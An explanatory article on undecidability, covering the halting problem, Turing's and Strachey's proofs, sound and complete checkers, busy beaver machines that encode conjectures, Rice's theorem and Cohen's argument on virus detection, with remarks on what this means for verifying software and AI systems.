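# Undecidability and the limits of verifying software and learned systems

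## Programs, properties and the halting problem

A question is undecidable when no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The result goes back to work that the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936, and people still raise it when someone claims to have verified a piece of software or claims that nobody ever could. It limits such claims less than its reputation suggests, because it applies to procedures meant for all programs and leaves open what people can prove about a particular one.

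A *program* is a finite text of instructions that a machine can follow. Its *input* is the data it starts from, and a *run* is everything the machine does when it follows the program on that input. A *property* is something that is either true or false of a program. Some properties make sense for almost any program, such as never dividing by zero, never reading past the end of a block of memory, or stopping on every input. Others are specific to one program or library, such as the rule that code must open a file before reading from it. These examples come from *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025), a textbook on tools that examine programs without running them. A *specification* is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. Verification checks a program against a specification, so a program can pass and still do damage if the specification is badly chosen.

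### Testing and verification

Testing a program means running it on some inputs and observing what happens, while verifying it means proving that its specification holds on every run. For example, suppose a loop starts from a whole number n and subtracts one as long as n is above zero. Since n falls by one on each pass, it cannot stay above zero for ever, which proves that the loop stops for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

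A slightly longer loop halves n if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops when n reaches 1. In 1937 Lothar Collatz conjectured that this loop, too, stops for every positive whole number. By 2020, as Møller and Schwartzbach report, people had checked every starting value up to 2⁶⁸, roughly 300 billion billion, but nobody had a proof. Those tests don't establish whether the loop stops for the next number.

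Testing can prove a function correct if it has only finitely many possible inputs and the tester tries them all, as the software writer Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. In practice there are often too many to try. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, each taking some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could say in advance which ones, so it had to be right on all of them. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal faults but can never show that there are none, at least while the tester treats the mechanism as a closed box. The alternative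 is to reason from the mechanism's structure. For a program, as he explained in *On the reliability of programs*, this means starting from the text, which is all anybody actually has, and establishing a claim about every computation the program may give rise to.

### The proof

That reasoning cannot be fully automated, because no program can read the text of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it stops.

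Suppose that somebody has written one, and call it H. It takes the text of a program p and an input x. It always stops, and it returns "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs for ever. A program's text is itself data, so p may perfectly well have its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own source file. Now write a short program Q that uses H as a subroutine:

```
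Q(p):
    answer = H(p, p)
    if answer is "yes":  loop for ever
    if answer is "no":   stop
```

Q takes a program text p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text as input. Q then runs forever if H outputs that p halts, and halts if H outputs that it doesn't. When Q is run on its own text, H has to determine whether that same run halts.

- If H returns "yes", its verdict is that Q stops on Q. But "yes" sends Q into an endless loop, so the verdict is wrong.
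- If H returns "no", its verdict is that Q runs for ever on Q. But "no" makes Q stop at once, so the verdict is wrong again.

H always stops with one answer or the other, so there is no third case. H is therefore wrong about Q however it works, and no checker can be right about every program.

Most textbooks now give the argument in this form. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a version of it as a letter to *The Computer Journal* (Strachey, 1965). He recalled that Turing had given him a proof in a railway carriage in 1953, and that he had promptly forgotten the details. He had since assumed that the proof must be long or complicated, but found that it took a few lines.

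Anyone who knows how the checker behaves can work out whether Q stops. Suppose the checker is a real tool that never gives a wrong verdict but may return "don't know". It cannot return "yes" or "no" on Q, since either would be wrong. If it returns "don't know", neither of Q's last two lines applies, so Q reaches the end of its text and stops. A second tool could include this case and get it right, but a different Q, built around the second tool, would defeat it.

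### Turing's own version

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares. The machine reads one square at a time, and a fixed table determines what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing encoded each table as a whole number, so that one machine could take another's code as input. He also designed a *universal* machine that reads the code of any other machine and reproduces its behaviour.

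Turing designed his machines to print the digits of a number for ever. He called a machine *circle-free* if it prints infinitely many digits and *circular* if it prints only finitely many. Suppose some machine D can always tell whether a machine is circle-free. Then we could build a machine M that goes through the whole numbers in order and uses D to pick out those that encode circle-free machines. M prints the first digit of the first such machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. Each stage takes finitely many steps, so M prints digits for ever and is circle-free. M must therefore eventually reach its own code number, which D will identify as circle-free. If M is the hundredth circle-free machine on the list, it must then work out its own hundredth digit before it can print that digit. M gets stuck there and prints nothing more, so it is also circular, and this contradiction shows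 that D cannot exist.

From this Turing derived a second result, that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, say 0. Suppose such a checker existed. For any machine A, we could use it to build a searcher that checks whether A prints a first 0, then a second, then a third, and so on, and that prints a 0 if and only if one of these checks fails. The searcher would then print a 0 if and only if A prints finitely many 0s, so applying the checker to the searcher would show whether A prints infinitely many. The same method works for 1s. Together, the two tests would distinguish circle-free machines from circular ones, which the first result shows is impossible.

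Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper. They still think it reasonable to give him qualified credit, since his printing problem and the halting problem are easily converted into each other. Halting becomes printing if the program is changed to print a special symbol just before it stops, and printing becomes halting if the program is changed to stop when the symbol appears. The two questions can have different answers for the same program. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, gives the example of a program that prints 0 once and then runs for ever. Stephen Kleene stated the halting problem in essentially its modern form in 1952, and Martin Davis put the name into print in 1958.

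### What the proof assumes

One assumption behind the undecidability of halting is unlimited memory. Turing's machines have an endless tape, and *Computability theory* (Mundici and Sieg, 1998) describes the whole theory as idealised in this sense because it sets no bound on the time or space a calculation may use. Real computers have finite memory, so halting is decidable for them in principle, though deciding it usually takes far too much computation to be practical.

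The other assumption is that one checker must be right about every program. Without that requirement, the impossibility result no longer applies. For any one program on any one input, either a checker that always returns "yes" or one that always returns "no" is right, though both are useless. Undecidability is therefore a property of a question asked over a whole family of programs, not of a single program. The software engineer Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, complains that people tend to object that a termination analyser is impossible, even though analysers give correct answers for very large classes of programs. Programmers can help by supplying a quantity that shrinks on every pass through a loop, as n did in the subtraction example.

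A language or machine is *Turing-complete* if, given unlimited memory and time, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Most ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete. The halting problem is undecidable for every Turing-complete language, so switching from one to another does not avoid it.

Undecidability also affects the many programs that are meant to run indefinitely. Wolfram, in *Halting problems*, notes that nobody designs an operating system to halt, and that the same question can be asked about other events, such as whether a particular cell in a grid ever turns a particular colour. Whether a program will ever crash is a question of the same kind. A 1953 theorem by Henry Rice extends undecidability to every property that depends only on what a program computes, except those that all programs have or all lack.

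### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A *decision procedure* for a question is a program that stops with the right yes or no for every instance. A question is *decidable* if it has a decision procedure and *undecidable* otherwise. Whether a whole number is prime is decidable, since a program can try dividing it by every smaller number above 1. Other texts often use "computable", "solvable" or "recursive" for "decidable", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) notes.

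The halting problem is undecidable, but it is *semi-decidable*, which means that a procedure can confirm every yes-instance in finite time but may run forever on a no-instance. For halting, the procedure is simply to run the program, which confirms that it halts once it does. If the program never halts, the run never ends, and waiting alone can't rule out that it will halt later.

A program can try triples of integers until it finds three whose cubes add up to 42. Whether such a triple exists was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when a search found one after more than a million hours of computing, so the program halts. Until then, nobody could tell from the unsuccessful search whether the program would eventually halt or run forever.

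If a program with no outside input returns to exactly the same state, memory included, it will repeat itself for ever, and an observer can detect that. But no general method can recognise a run that neither stops nor repeats, as Hamkins and Nenu put it. If a procedure could confirm every case of running for ever, one could run it alongside the program itself. One of the two would always give an answer, and together they would form the decision procedure that the proof rules out. Similarly, a tool that looks for crashes by exploring runs can find a crash that exists, but if the program has none, the search may never end.

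### Sound and complete checkers

Real checkers make mistakes or decline to answer, and it matters which way they err. Meyer sorts the results into four outcomes. For a checker that either certifies a property or gives a warning, they are these:

| | The program has the property | The program lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The checker certifies** | correct certificate | missed violation |
| **The checker warns** | false alarm | caught violation |

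A checker is *sound* if it certifies only programs that have the property, so it never misses a violation. It is *complete* if it certifies every program that has the property, so it never raises a false alarm. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that warns about every program is sound and one that certifies every program is complete. A checker that always stops and is both sound and complete is a decision procedure, and no decision procedure exists for an undecidable property.

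Designers therefore have to give something up. Meyer thinks it is generally better to accept some false alarms than to miss faults, but adds that users soon abandon a tool that buries its useful warnings under spurious ones. Some tools also give up strict soundness in places because certain features of real programming languages are very hard to analyse.

The meaning of "sound" varies with the kind of tool and with who is using the word. Course slides from the University of Washington's *Static & dynamic analysis* distinguish verification tools, which can be trusted when they report that a program is right, from "linting" tools, which can be trusted when they report that it is wrong. Møller and Schwartzbach observe that people call a verification tool sound when it misses no errors of the kind it targets, but call an automated testing tool sound when every error it reports is genuine. The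 coding standard of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University uses "complete" for a tool that misses no violations and "sound" for one that raises no false alarms, which is the reverse of the usage here. A buyer who is told that a product is sound should therefore ask whether it misses no errors or raises no false alarms, and for which property.

### The order of work

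Anyone who has to say what can be guaranteed about a system should start with a precise question that specifies the property, the program or family of programs, the inputs and the available memory. It makes sense to ask whether the question is decidable only after these are fixed. If the question concerns one program, undecidability does not settle it, and the practical problem is to find a proof or a counterexample. If it concerns a whole family and is undecidable, the choice is between restricting the family and accepting a checker that sometimes fails to answer or answers wrongly. If it is decidable, deciding it may still take too much time or memory. The next steps are to choose a method and then interpret the result carefully, because a proof holds only for its specification and its assumptions about the machine, and tests cover only the runs they include. The same steps apply to a neural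 network or an AI agent, although specifying exactly what such a system must not do can be the hardest step.

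## Stating the question: one program or all programs, and which kind of property

The question "does this software stop?" does not specify which programs it covers, on which inputs, or by when they must stop, and its difficulty depends on these details. With a limit of a million steps, the question is decidable for every program and input, because a procedure can run the program for that long and check whether it has stopped. Without the limit, it is the halting problem, which is undecidable, although a run can still confirm that a program stops. If the program must stop on every one of infinitely many inputs, no finite number of runs can confirm either answer.

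Logicians express these differences with quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". "Program p halts on input x" means that there is a step at which p, started on x, stops. "Program p halts on every input" means that for every x there is such a step. An undecidability result means that no procedure is right for every program in the family, which adds a "for every" that ranges over programs. This last quantifier is easy to drop in conversation, and the result then seems to apply to each program separately.

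### Families and single cases

A constant answer is enough to decide a question about any single program, as Poonen (2012) points out in *Undecidable problems*, a survey of undecidability results across mathematics. Similarly, a fixed list of answers is enough for any finite family. Three programs allow eight possible lists of yes-or-no answers, one of which is right. In general, as *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) explains in an appendix, a question with ν instances has 2^ν possible lists, and a procedure that reads out the right one decides the question. Only a question with infinitely many instances can be undecidable, and even then it may be trivial. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) gives an example from machine learning, the question of whether a learner can succeed on a given class of rules. A constant answer decides this question for any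 family that contains only learnable classes or only unlearnable ones. The question also has no clear meaning until someone fixes a family whose members a procedure can take as input.

Calling a question about one program decidable therefore means little. The important issue is whether somebody can prove the answer, and a proof can be very hard to find even when the program is tiny.

### Machines that encode conjectures

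Goldbach's 1742 conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can go through the even numbers from 4 upward, try all pairs of smaller primes for each, and halt if no pair gives the right sum. The program halts if and only if the conjecture is false, so determining whether this one program halts would settle the conjecture.

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built such a machine with 4,888 states. It uses two tape symbols and starts on a blank tape, as do all the machines below unless stated otherwise. They wrote the search in their own programming language and compiled it into a Turing machine, which was convenient but used many more states than so simple a statement needs. Machines designed directly soon needed far fewer. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*, a catalogue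 that researchers in the field maintain, lists a 25-state machine from 2016, whose behaviour has a machine-checked proof, and a 21-state machine, with a table of only 42 entries, that Google DeepMind produced in October 2026.

Yedidia and Aaronson also encoded the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In its usual form it concerns the zeros of a function on the complex numbers, which a Turing machine cannot conveniently search. They used an equivalent statement about whole numbers, that for every n ≥ 1

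(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/δ(n) − n²/2)² < 36n³,

where δ(n) is a product of primes that a program can calculate from n. The machine multiplies out the fractions, compares the two sides for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halts if the inequality ever fails. It has 5,372 states. Later in 2016 Aaronson, in *Three announcements*, reported a 744-state version by Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and himself. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Joseph Shunia reduced the number to 120 in September 2026 and Google DeepMind to 95 a month later.

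These machines never halt. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports. A procedure that always answers "no" was already correct for these machines before the proof. Similarly, James Randels described a machine in a 1965 dissertation that halts only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof of the theorem showed that it never halts.

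Not every conjecture fits this scheme. It works for statements of the form "every number x passes this test", where a program can test each x in finite time. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, note that such statements are common in mathematics, and that each can be restated as the question of whether a particular machine halts when started on a blank tape. The conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 does not have this form, since no finite calculation could show that a given pair is the last.

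### Busy beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed looking at all small machines at once. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes. Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. So no procedure computes BB(n) for every n. But each value is an ordinary whole number, and people have proved that the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

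The fifth busy beaver number, BB(5), is 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for this many steps before halting. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove that no five-state machine that halts runs longer. An online collaboration, most of whose contributors had no academic affiliation, proved it in 2024.

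There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines. Blanchard and colleagues describe how a systematic enumeration reduced these to 181,385,789 that needed separate treatment. The collaborators then wrote "deciders", programs that each settle halting for a large class of machines. A configuration is the tape's contents together with the head's position and the machine's state. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. If such a set exists, the machine runs for ever. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many to simulate one by one. The collaborators wrote the whole argument in Coq, a program for composing and checking formal proofs, so readers don't have to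 take it on trust that every machine was covered.

No universal decider can exist, but Blanchard and colleagues settled this family with a handful of partial deciders and thirteen special proofs.

The value of BB(6) is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound from June 2025 that is a tower of powers of ten (10 to the 10 to the 10 and so on). The height of this tower is itself a tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a third tower of about eight tens. Quanta Magazine (2025) observed that even the much smaller bound from 2022 has more decimal digits than the universe has atoms. So although halting is semi-decidable, waiting for a machine to halt may be useless in practice, even if it has only six states and does halt.

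BusyBeaverWiki also counts the six-state machines whose halting nobody has settled. The list fell from 1,458,704 in May 2023 to 608 on 30 October 2026, with machines known to behave alike counted once. One of those left, Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they would in coin tosses, this becomes ever less likely as the sequence goes on, so researchers expect Antihydra to run for ever, but nobody knows how to prove it. Nobody designed Antihydra to be difficult; the collaborators found it while going through the six-state machines.

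### A machine that the usual axioms cannot settle

Some machines never halt, but the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove it. Most of modern mathematics is founded on the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, or ZFC. One machine derives every theorem of ZFC, one after another, and halts if it reaches a contradiction such as 0 = 1. It runs for ever if and only if ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZFC is consistent, nobody can prove its consistency from ZFC alone. In that case the machine never halts, and ZFC contains no proof that it never halts.

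Yedidia and Aaronson published the first reasonably small explicit machine of this kind, with 7,910 states. To save states, they had it search for a counterexample to a statement about infinite graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman, which implies that ZFC is consistent, instead of searching directly for contradictions. A dozen improvements have since lowered the record. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives it as 215 states, reached by Vladimir Reshetnikov on 21 October 2026.

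The recent records are also better supported than the early ones. The 7,910-state machine depends on a result of Friedman's that has no published proof. When the record stood at 432 states, Ligocki, in a discussion with fellow busy beaver researcher House, thought that all the later machines could contain minor bugs, because the constructions are intricate and, as far as he knew, nobody had formally verified one. The record machines of 254, 230 and 215 states have machine-checked proofs.

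Nobody can prove the true value of BB(215) from ZFC either, if ZFC is consistent. Anyone who could would also be able to prove that the 215-state machine never halts, by running it for that many steps and seeing that it had not halted. BB(5) has been proved, so the smallest n for which ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) is somewhere from 6 to 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20, and in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* he speculated that it might be 7, 8 or 9.

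Mathematicians sometimes call a statement "undecidable" when the axioms neither prove nor refute it. This differs from the undecidability of a family of questions, and Poonen recommends the word "independent" for such statements. Independence is always relative to particular axioms. For example, adding the assumption that ZFC is consistent gives an immediate proof that the 215-state machine never halts. Full independence also requires slightly more than consistency, as *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) explains. A consistent theory could still prove something false about whole numbers, such as that the machine halts when it never does.

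The two ideas are nonetheless connected. Suppose a question is undecidable over a family, and take any axioms that a program can list and that prove nothing false about the family. If every instance had a proof or a disproof, a program could decide the question by searching through all possible proofs until it found one or the other. So some instances must be independent of the axioms. Poonen shows that there must be infinitely many, because a program could store the answers to a finite number of exceptions.

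Undecidability therefore matters for single programs, because whatever axioms people agree on, some programs run for ever without a proof that they do. It does not identify any particular piece of software as one of them. That requires an argument about the specific program, like the one Yedidia and Aaronson gave for theirs. Even for Antihydra, nobody has such an argument, only a long record of failed attempts.

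### Safety and liveness

The property also affects what can be learned from running a program. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and any violation can be observed after finitely many steps. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch of a run can refute it, because the good thing may still happen later.

| Requirement on a run | Kind | What a finite run can show |
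|---|---|---|
| never divides by zero | safety | a violation |
| never stops with a wrong answer | safety | a violation |
| answers every request within five seconds | safety | a violation |
| eventually stops | liveness | that it holds |
| eventually answers every request, for as long as requests arrive | liveness | neither |

"Never halts" is a safety property whose bad event is halting. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, a program that searches for counterexamples will refute it in a finite run, but no finite run of that program can prove it true. Many ordinary requirements combine safety with liveness. A sorting program, for example, must never stop with a wrongly sorted list, and it must eventually stop. A program that runs forever meets the first requirement, so a proof of that requirement alone may be of little use to the user.

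A deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. If a server must answer "eventually", even a year without an answer doesn't prove a fault, but if it must answer within five seconds, any longer wait does. The version with a deadline is usually closer to what the customer wants, and a test can catch violations. It is also stricter, since a server may answer every request and still miss the deadline.

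### One input or every input

The number of inputs matters as well. If a safety property has to hold on all inputs, one bad run on one input still refutes it, and a search that keeps adding inputs and running each for longer will find such a run if one exists. A single run can confirm that a program halts on one input. But runs can neither confirm nor refute that a program halts on every input, because there are infinitely many inputs to try and a run that fails to halt never ends.

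No procedure can confirm every case in which a program halts on all inputs, so the question is not semi-decidable. Given any program p and input x, we can write a new program that receives a number n, runs p on x for n steps, goes into an endless loop if p has halted by then, and otherwise stops. The new program halts on every input exactly when p never halts on x. A procedure that could confirm every case of halting on all inputs could therefore confirm every case of running for ever, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable. The opposite question, whether a program fails to halt on some input, is not semi-decidable either. A program that ignores its own input and runs p on x fails to halt on some input exactly when p runs for ever on x, so a procedure that could confirm every such failure could again confirm every case of running for ever.

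The Collatz conjecture is a question of this harder kind. *Simulation of the Collatz 3x+1 function by Turing machines* (2014) describes a machine with three states and ten symbols that halts on every positive whole number if and only if the conjecture is true. A number could violate the conjecture by leading into a new cycle, which a program would eventually detect, or by growing without limit, which no finite calculation would reveal. A weaker conjecture is that no new cycles exist. A machine that starts on a blank tape can search for such a cycle and halt if it finds one, and BusyBeaverWiki lists a version with 14 states.

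A claim that a program "terminates" can mean that it stopped on the inputs somebody tried or that it stops on all inputs. Only the second meaning requires a proof, but a buyer cannot tell from the word alone which is meant.

### Almost all programs

In one common model of computation, the hard cases of the halting problem are rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that a fast procedure correctly decides halting for a share of all n-state machines that approaches 100% as n grows.

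Their machines have a tape with a left-hand end, and a run breaks off if the head moves past it. The procedure runs a machine for at most n steps and answers if the machine halts or falls off the tape before it repeats a state. This nearly always works. If a very large instruction table is filled in at random, the machine almost certainly enters a new state at each of the first several steps, and a new state is as likely to send the head left as right. The head therefore moves like a random walk that starts at the edge of the tape, and by a theorem of Pólya, such a walk eventually steps over the edge with probability one. When n is large enough, this almost always happens before any state repeats.

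So nearly all of these machines fail trivially, before they have computed anything useful. Hamkins and Miasnikov acknowledge this, comparing their result to counting every text with a syntax error as a program that does nothing, which would make almost every "program" trivial and leave the interesting ones a vanishing minority. Their proof also depends on the head falling off the edge of the tape, so it does not work if the tape is endless in both directions. For that model, they could settle halting only for the machines whose tables contain no instruction to halt, which are 1/e², or about 13.5%, of the total.

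The share also depends on how one lists the instances. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that one can spread the instances of any undecidable question among trivial ones until the hard cases have a share of zero, without making any hard case easier. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set "almost decidable" if a procedure can decide it on some decidable collection of inputs with a share of one, and notes that such a set may still be undecidable.

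Programs people write are not random tables, so these theorems give no estimate of how often a checker will succeed on them. A vendor who says a tool settles 99% of programs should specify which programs the figure covers and how they were chosen.

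## Showing that a property is undecidable

The proof that halting is undecidable used a program built to contradict its own checker. Most other questions can be handled by an easier method called a *reduction*, which translates one question into another so that a decision procedure for the second would give one for the first. If the first question is undecidable, the second is too. The earlier argument that no procedure can confirm every case of halting on all inputs was a reduction, since it turned any program p into one that halts on every input exactly when p runs forever.

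### A reduction step by step

Suppose a checker D reads the text of any program, always stops, and correctly determines whether the program ever deletes the file accounts.db. A reduction shows in three steps that D cannot exist.

1. Choose a question that is known to be undecidable. The halting problem is the usual choice: does program p halt on input x?
2. Write a translator that turns every instance of that question into an instance of the new one. Here the translator takes p and x and writes the text of a new program T:

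```
T():
    simulate p on x
    delete accounts.db
```

3. Check both directions. If p halts on x, the simulation ends and T deletes the file. If p runs for ever on x, T never gets past its first line, so it never deletes the file.

D's answer about T is therefore also the right answer to whether p halts on x. The translator writes T without running it, so it always stops, even if T would not. Together, the translator and D would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

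The second direction is easy to get wrong. Suppose T ran p directly instead of simulating it, and p deleted accounts.db and then went into an endless loop. T would delete the file although p never halts. In a simulation, p's commands change only simulated files. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans reduces the halting problem to virus detection, using a new program that runs p and then infects a file. He avoids the same problem by redirecting p's file operations to a temporary copy of the file system. His final formula has a stray "not" in front of the detector's output, so it classifies a program as halting exactly when it doesn't halt. Deleting the "not" fixes the formula, and his conclusion still holds.

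The translation also has to go from the undecidable question to the new one. A translation in the opposite direction doesn't show that the new question is undecidable. For example, we can turn "is n prime?" into a halting question by writing a program that halts exactly when n is prime, but primality is decidable.

This reduction also shows that "never deletes accounts.db" is not semi-decidable. A procedure that could confirm every case where a program never deletes the file could also confirm every case where a program runs for ever, and no procedure can do that. "Deletes accounts.db at some point" is semi-decidable, because one can run the program and watch for the deletion.

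### Rice's theorem

Almost any other action could replace the deletion in T's second line. Rice (1953) proved a general theorem of this kind in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The theorem is now usually stated using two definitions.

A property of programs is *extensional* if it depends only on what a program computes. More exactly, if two programs run for ever on the same inputs and return the same outputs on all others, either both have the property or neither does. "Returns 0 on input 5" is extensional, while "contains a loop" is not. A property is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

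Rice's theorem states that, for programs in any Turing-complete language, every non-trivial extensional property is undecidable.

To prove it, take any such property and let Loop be a program that runs forever on every input. Loop either has the property or lacks it.

Suppose first that Loop lacks it, as it would if the property were "returns the square of every input". Since the property is non-trivial, some program G has it. For any p and x, write this program:

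```
T(y):
    simulate p on x and discard the result
    run G on y and return its result
```

If p halts on x, T behaves as G does on every input. G has the property and the property is extensional, so T has it too. If p runs forever on x, T runs forever on every input, as Loop does, so T lacks the property. A decision procedure for the property would therefore decide whether p halts on x.

Now suppose that Loop has the property, as it does when the property is "never returns a negative number". Choose a program G that lacks the property and build T in the same way. Then T lacks the property if p halts on x and has it if p runs for ever. A decision procedure for the property would again decide halting, with "yes" and "no" swapped. The property is not even semi-decidable, since confirming it for T would confirm that p runs for ever. Many safety requirements on outputs are of this kind, because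 a program that never returns anything satisfies them.

For each property, a suitable G exists, and the same G works for every p and x, so the proof does not require a method for finding G.

Rice worked with sets of numbers, each given by a program that outputs its members. He concluded that no general method can extract any information about the set from the program, but he noted a limit to this result in the original paper: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

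He also showed that a property can remain undecidable even when every program in the family is certain to stop. For example, suppose a program receives a number n, simulates p on x for n steps, and returns 1 if p has halted by then and 0 otherwise. It stops on every input, but it returns 1 for some n if and only if p halts on x. Whether such a program ever returns 1 is therefore undecidable. Rice proved the same for every property of a program's set of outputs that some of these programs have and others lack. However, the output on any one input can be found by running the program until it stops.

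### Which properties a procedure can confirm

Some undecidable properties are still semi-decidable, and the Rice–Shapiro theorem describes which extensional ones are. A finite amount of observed behaviour must be enough to establish the property, whatever the program does on other inputs. More precisely, there must be a list of finite input-output tables, which a program can generate, such that a program has the property exactly when its behaviour includes at least one of them.

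"Returns 0 on some input" meets this condition. There is one table for each input, and its only entry maps that input to 0. A procedure can run the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer until it finds a match. "Returns 0 on every input" fails the condition because no finite table guarantees it.

Rice proved that any property with such a list is semi-decidable. He conjectured that every semi-decidable property has one, and later work confirmed this. Two reductions show why the conjecture holds. Both assume that some procedure can confirm every case of the property.

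- Suppose a program that returns the outputs in a finite table, and runs for ever on all other inputs, has the property, but some program G that agrees with the table and answers further inputs lacks it. Let T return the table's output if its input is in the table, and otherwise simulate p on x and then run G. If p runs for ever on x, T has the property, and if p halts, T behaves like G and lacks it.
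- Suppose G has the property but no finite part of its behaviour does. Let T, on input y, simulate p on x for y steps, go into an endless loop if p has halted by then, and otherwise run G on y. If p runs for ever on x, T behaves like G and has the property. If p halts, T answers only finitely many inputs and lacks it.

Either way, confirming the property for T would confirm that p runs forever, which no procedure can always do. So every program with the property has some finite part that is sufficient. The procedure that confirms the property can then generate the list by checking all finite tables in parallel.

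### What Rice's theorem does not cover

Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. An algorithm can decide whether a program contains an "if" statement or has more than 1,000 lines by reading the text.

"Halts within 1,000 steps" concerns behaviour, but it is not extensional, because adding 1,000 idle steps to the start of a program can change the answer without changing any output. The property is decidable for a given input. For a Turing machine it is decidable even over all inputs, since the machine can read at most 1,000 squares in 1,000 steps, leaving finitely many cases to try. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College give a similar example, whether a machine ever uses more than 500 squares of tape on a given input. This is also decidable, because a machine that stays within 500 squares has finitely many configurations and must eventually halt or repeat one.

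Other properties that are not extensional are still undecidable. Two programs can both return 0 on every input even though one executes line 40 and the other skips it, so "reaches line 40" is not extensional and Rice's theorem does not apply. A direct reduction from the halting problem shows that the property is undecidable. A program can simulate p on x in its first 39 lines and have a harmless instruction on line 40, so that it reaches line 40 if and only if p halts on x. Whether deleting a file is part of "what a program computes" is a matter of definition, and the direct reduction to D's question made it unnecessary to decide.

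Like the halting result, the theorem does not apply to one fixed program or to any finite list of programs.

The proof applies to a restricted family of programs only if T belongs to that family. It fails if every program in the family has the same fixed amount of memory, because none of them can then simulate an arbitrary p. A restriction may make one question decidable but not another. Wolfram Science's *Examples of undecidability* compares regular and context-free languages, which are two kinds of sets of strings. Regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed finite memory can recognise, and questions about them are always decidable. To recognise context-free languages, the machine also needs a stack of unlimited depth, in which it can reach only the top item. It is decidable whether a context-free language is finite, but not whether it contains every possible string.

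Bergstra and Ponse (2004) showed in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* that a tool can decide whether a program with finitely many states risks a forbidden action, even if the program also has a stack. This security question becomes undecidable if the program has an unlimited Turing tape.

### Cohen's argument about computer viruses

In November 1983 the computer scientist Fred Cohen prepared a virus for a Unix system in eight hours of expert work. In each of five trials, it gave him full control of the system in under an hour. He then argued that no program could reliably detect viruses, first in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and then in a journal article, *Computer Viruses* (1987). He called a program a virus if it can infect others, which means changing them so that they carry a copy of it, whether exact or altered.

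Suppose that a detector D returns "yes" for every virus and "no" for every other program. Cohen's counterexample, stripped to its essentials, is this program:

```
V():
    if D(V) is "no":  infect another program
```

If D returns "yes", V infects nothing and is not a virus. If D returns "no", V infects another program and is a virus. D is wrong in both cases.

Selçuk, Orhan and Batur report in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* that Franz Steinparz pointed out a small gap in the argument in 1991. V runs D, so if D infects other programs, V does too, and D can correctly return "yes". The argument therefore rules out only detectors that are not viruses themselves. Cohen gave a more formal proof in 1989 by a reduction from the halting problem. The gap also closes if V simulates D with all file operations redirected.

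Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns, in *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection*, object that the infecting code plays no part in the proof. Any other instruction could replace it, so in their view Cohen proved something about the equality of programs and nothing specific to viruses. They are right that the argument is general, but it is still valid, because D misjudges V when the code in that place does infect other programs. Their more serious objection is that a Turing machine has no "other programs" to infect, so a definition of a virus has to include the computer's files and the names that lead to them. Cohen's definition is also too broad for practical use. As he noted himself, it counts a compiler that compiles a new version of itself as a virus, so even a perfect detector for this definition would flag legitimate software.

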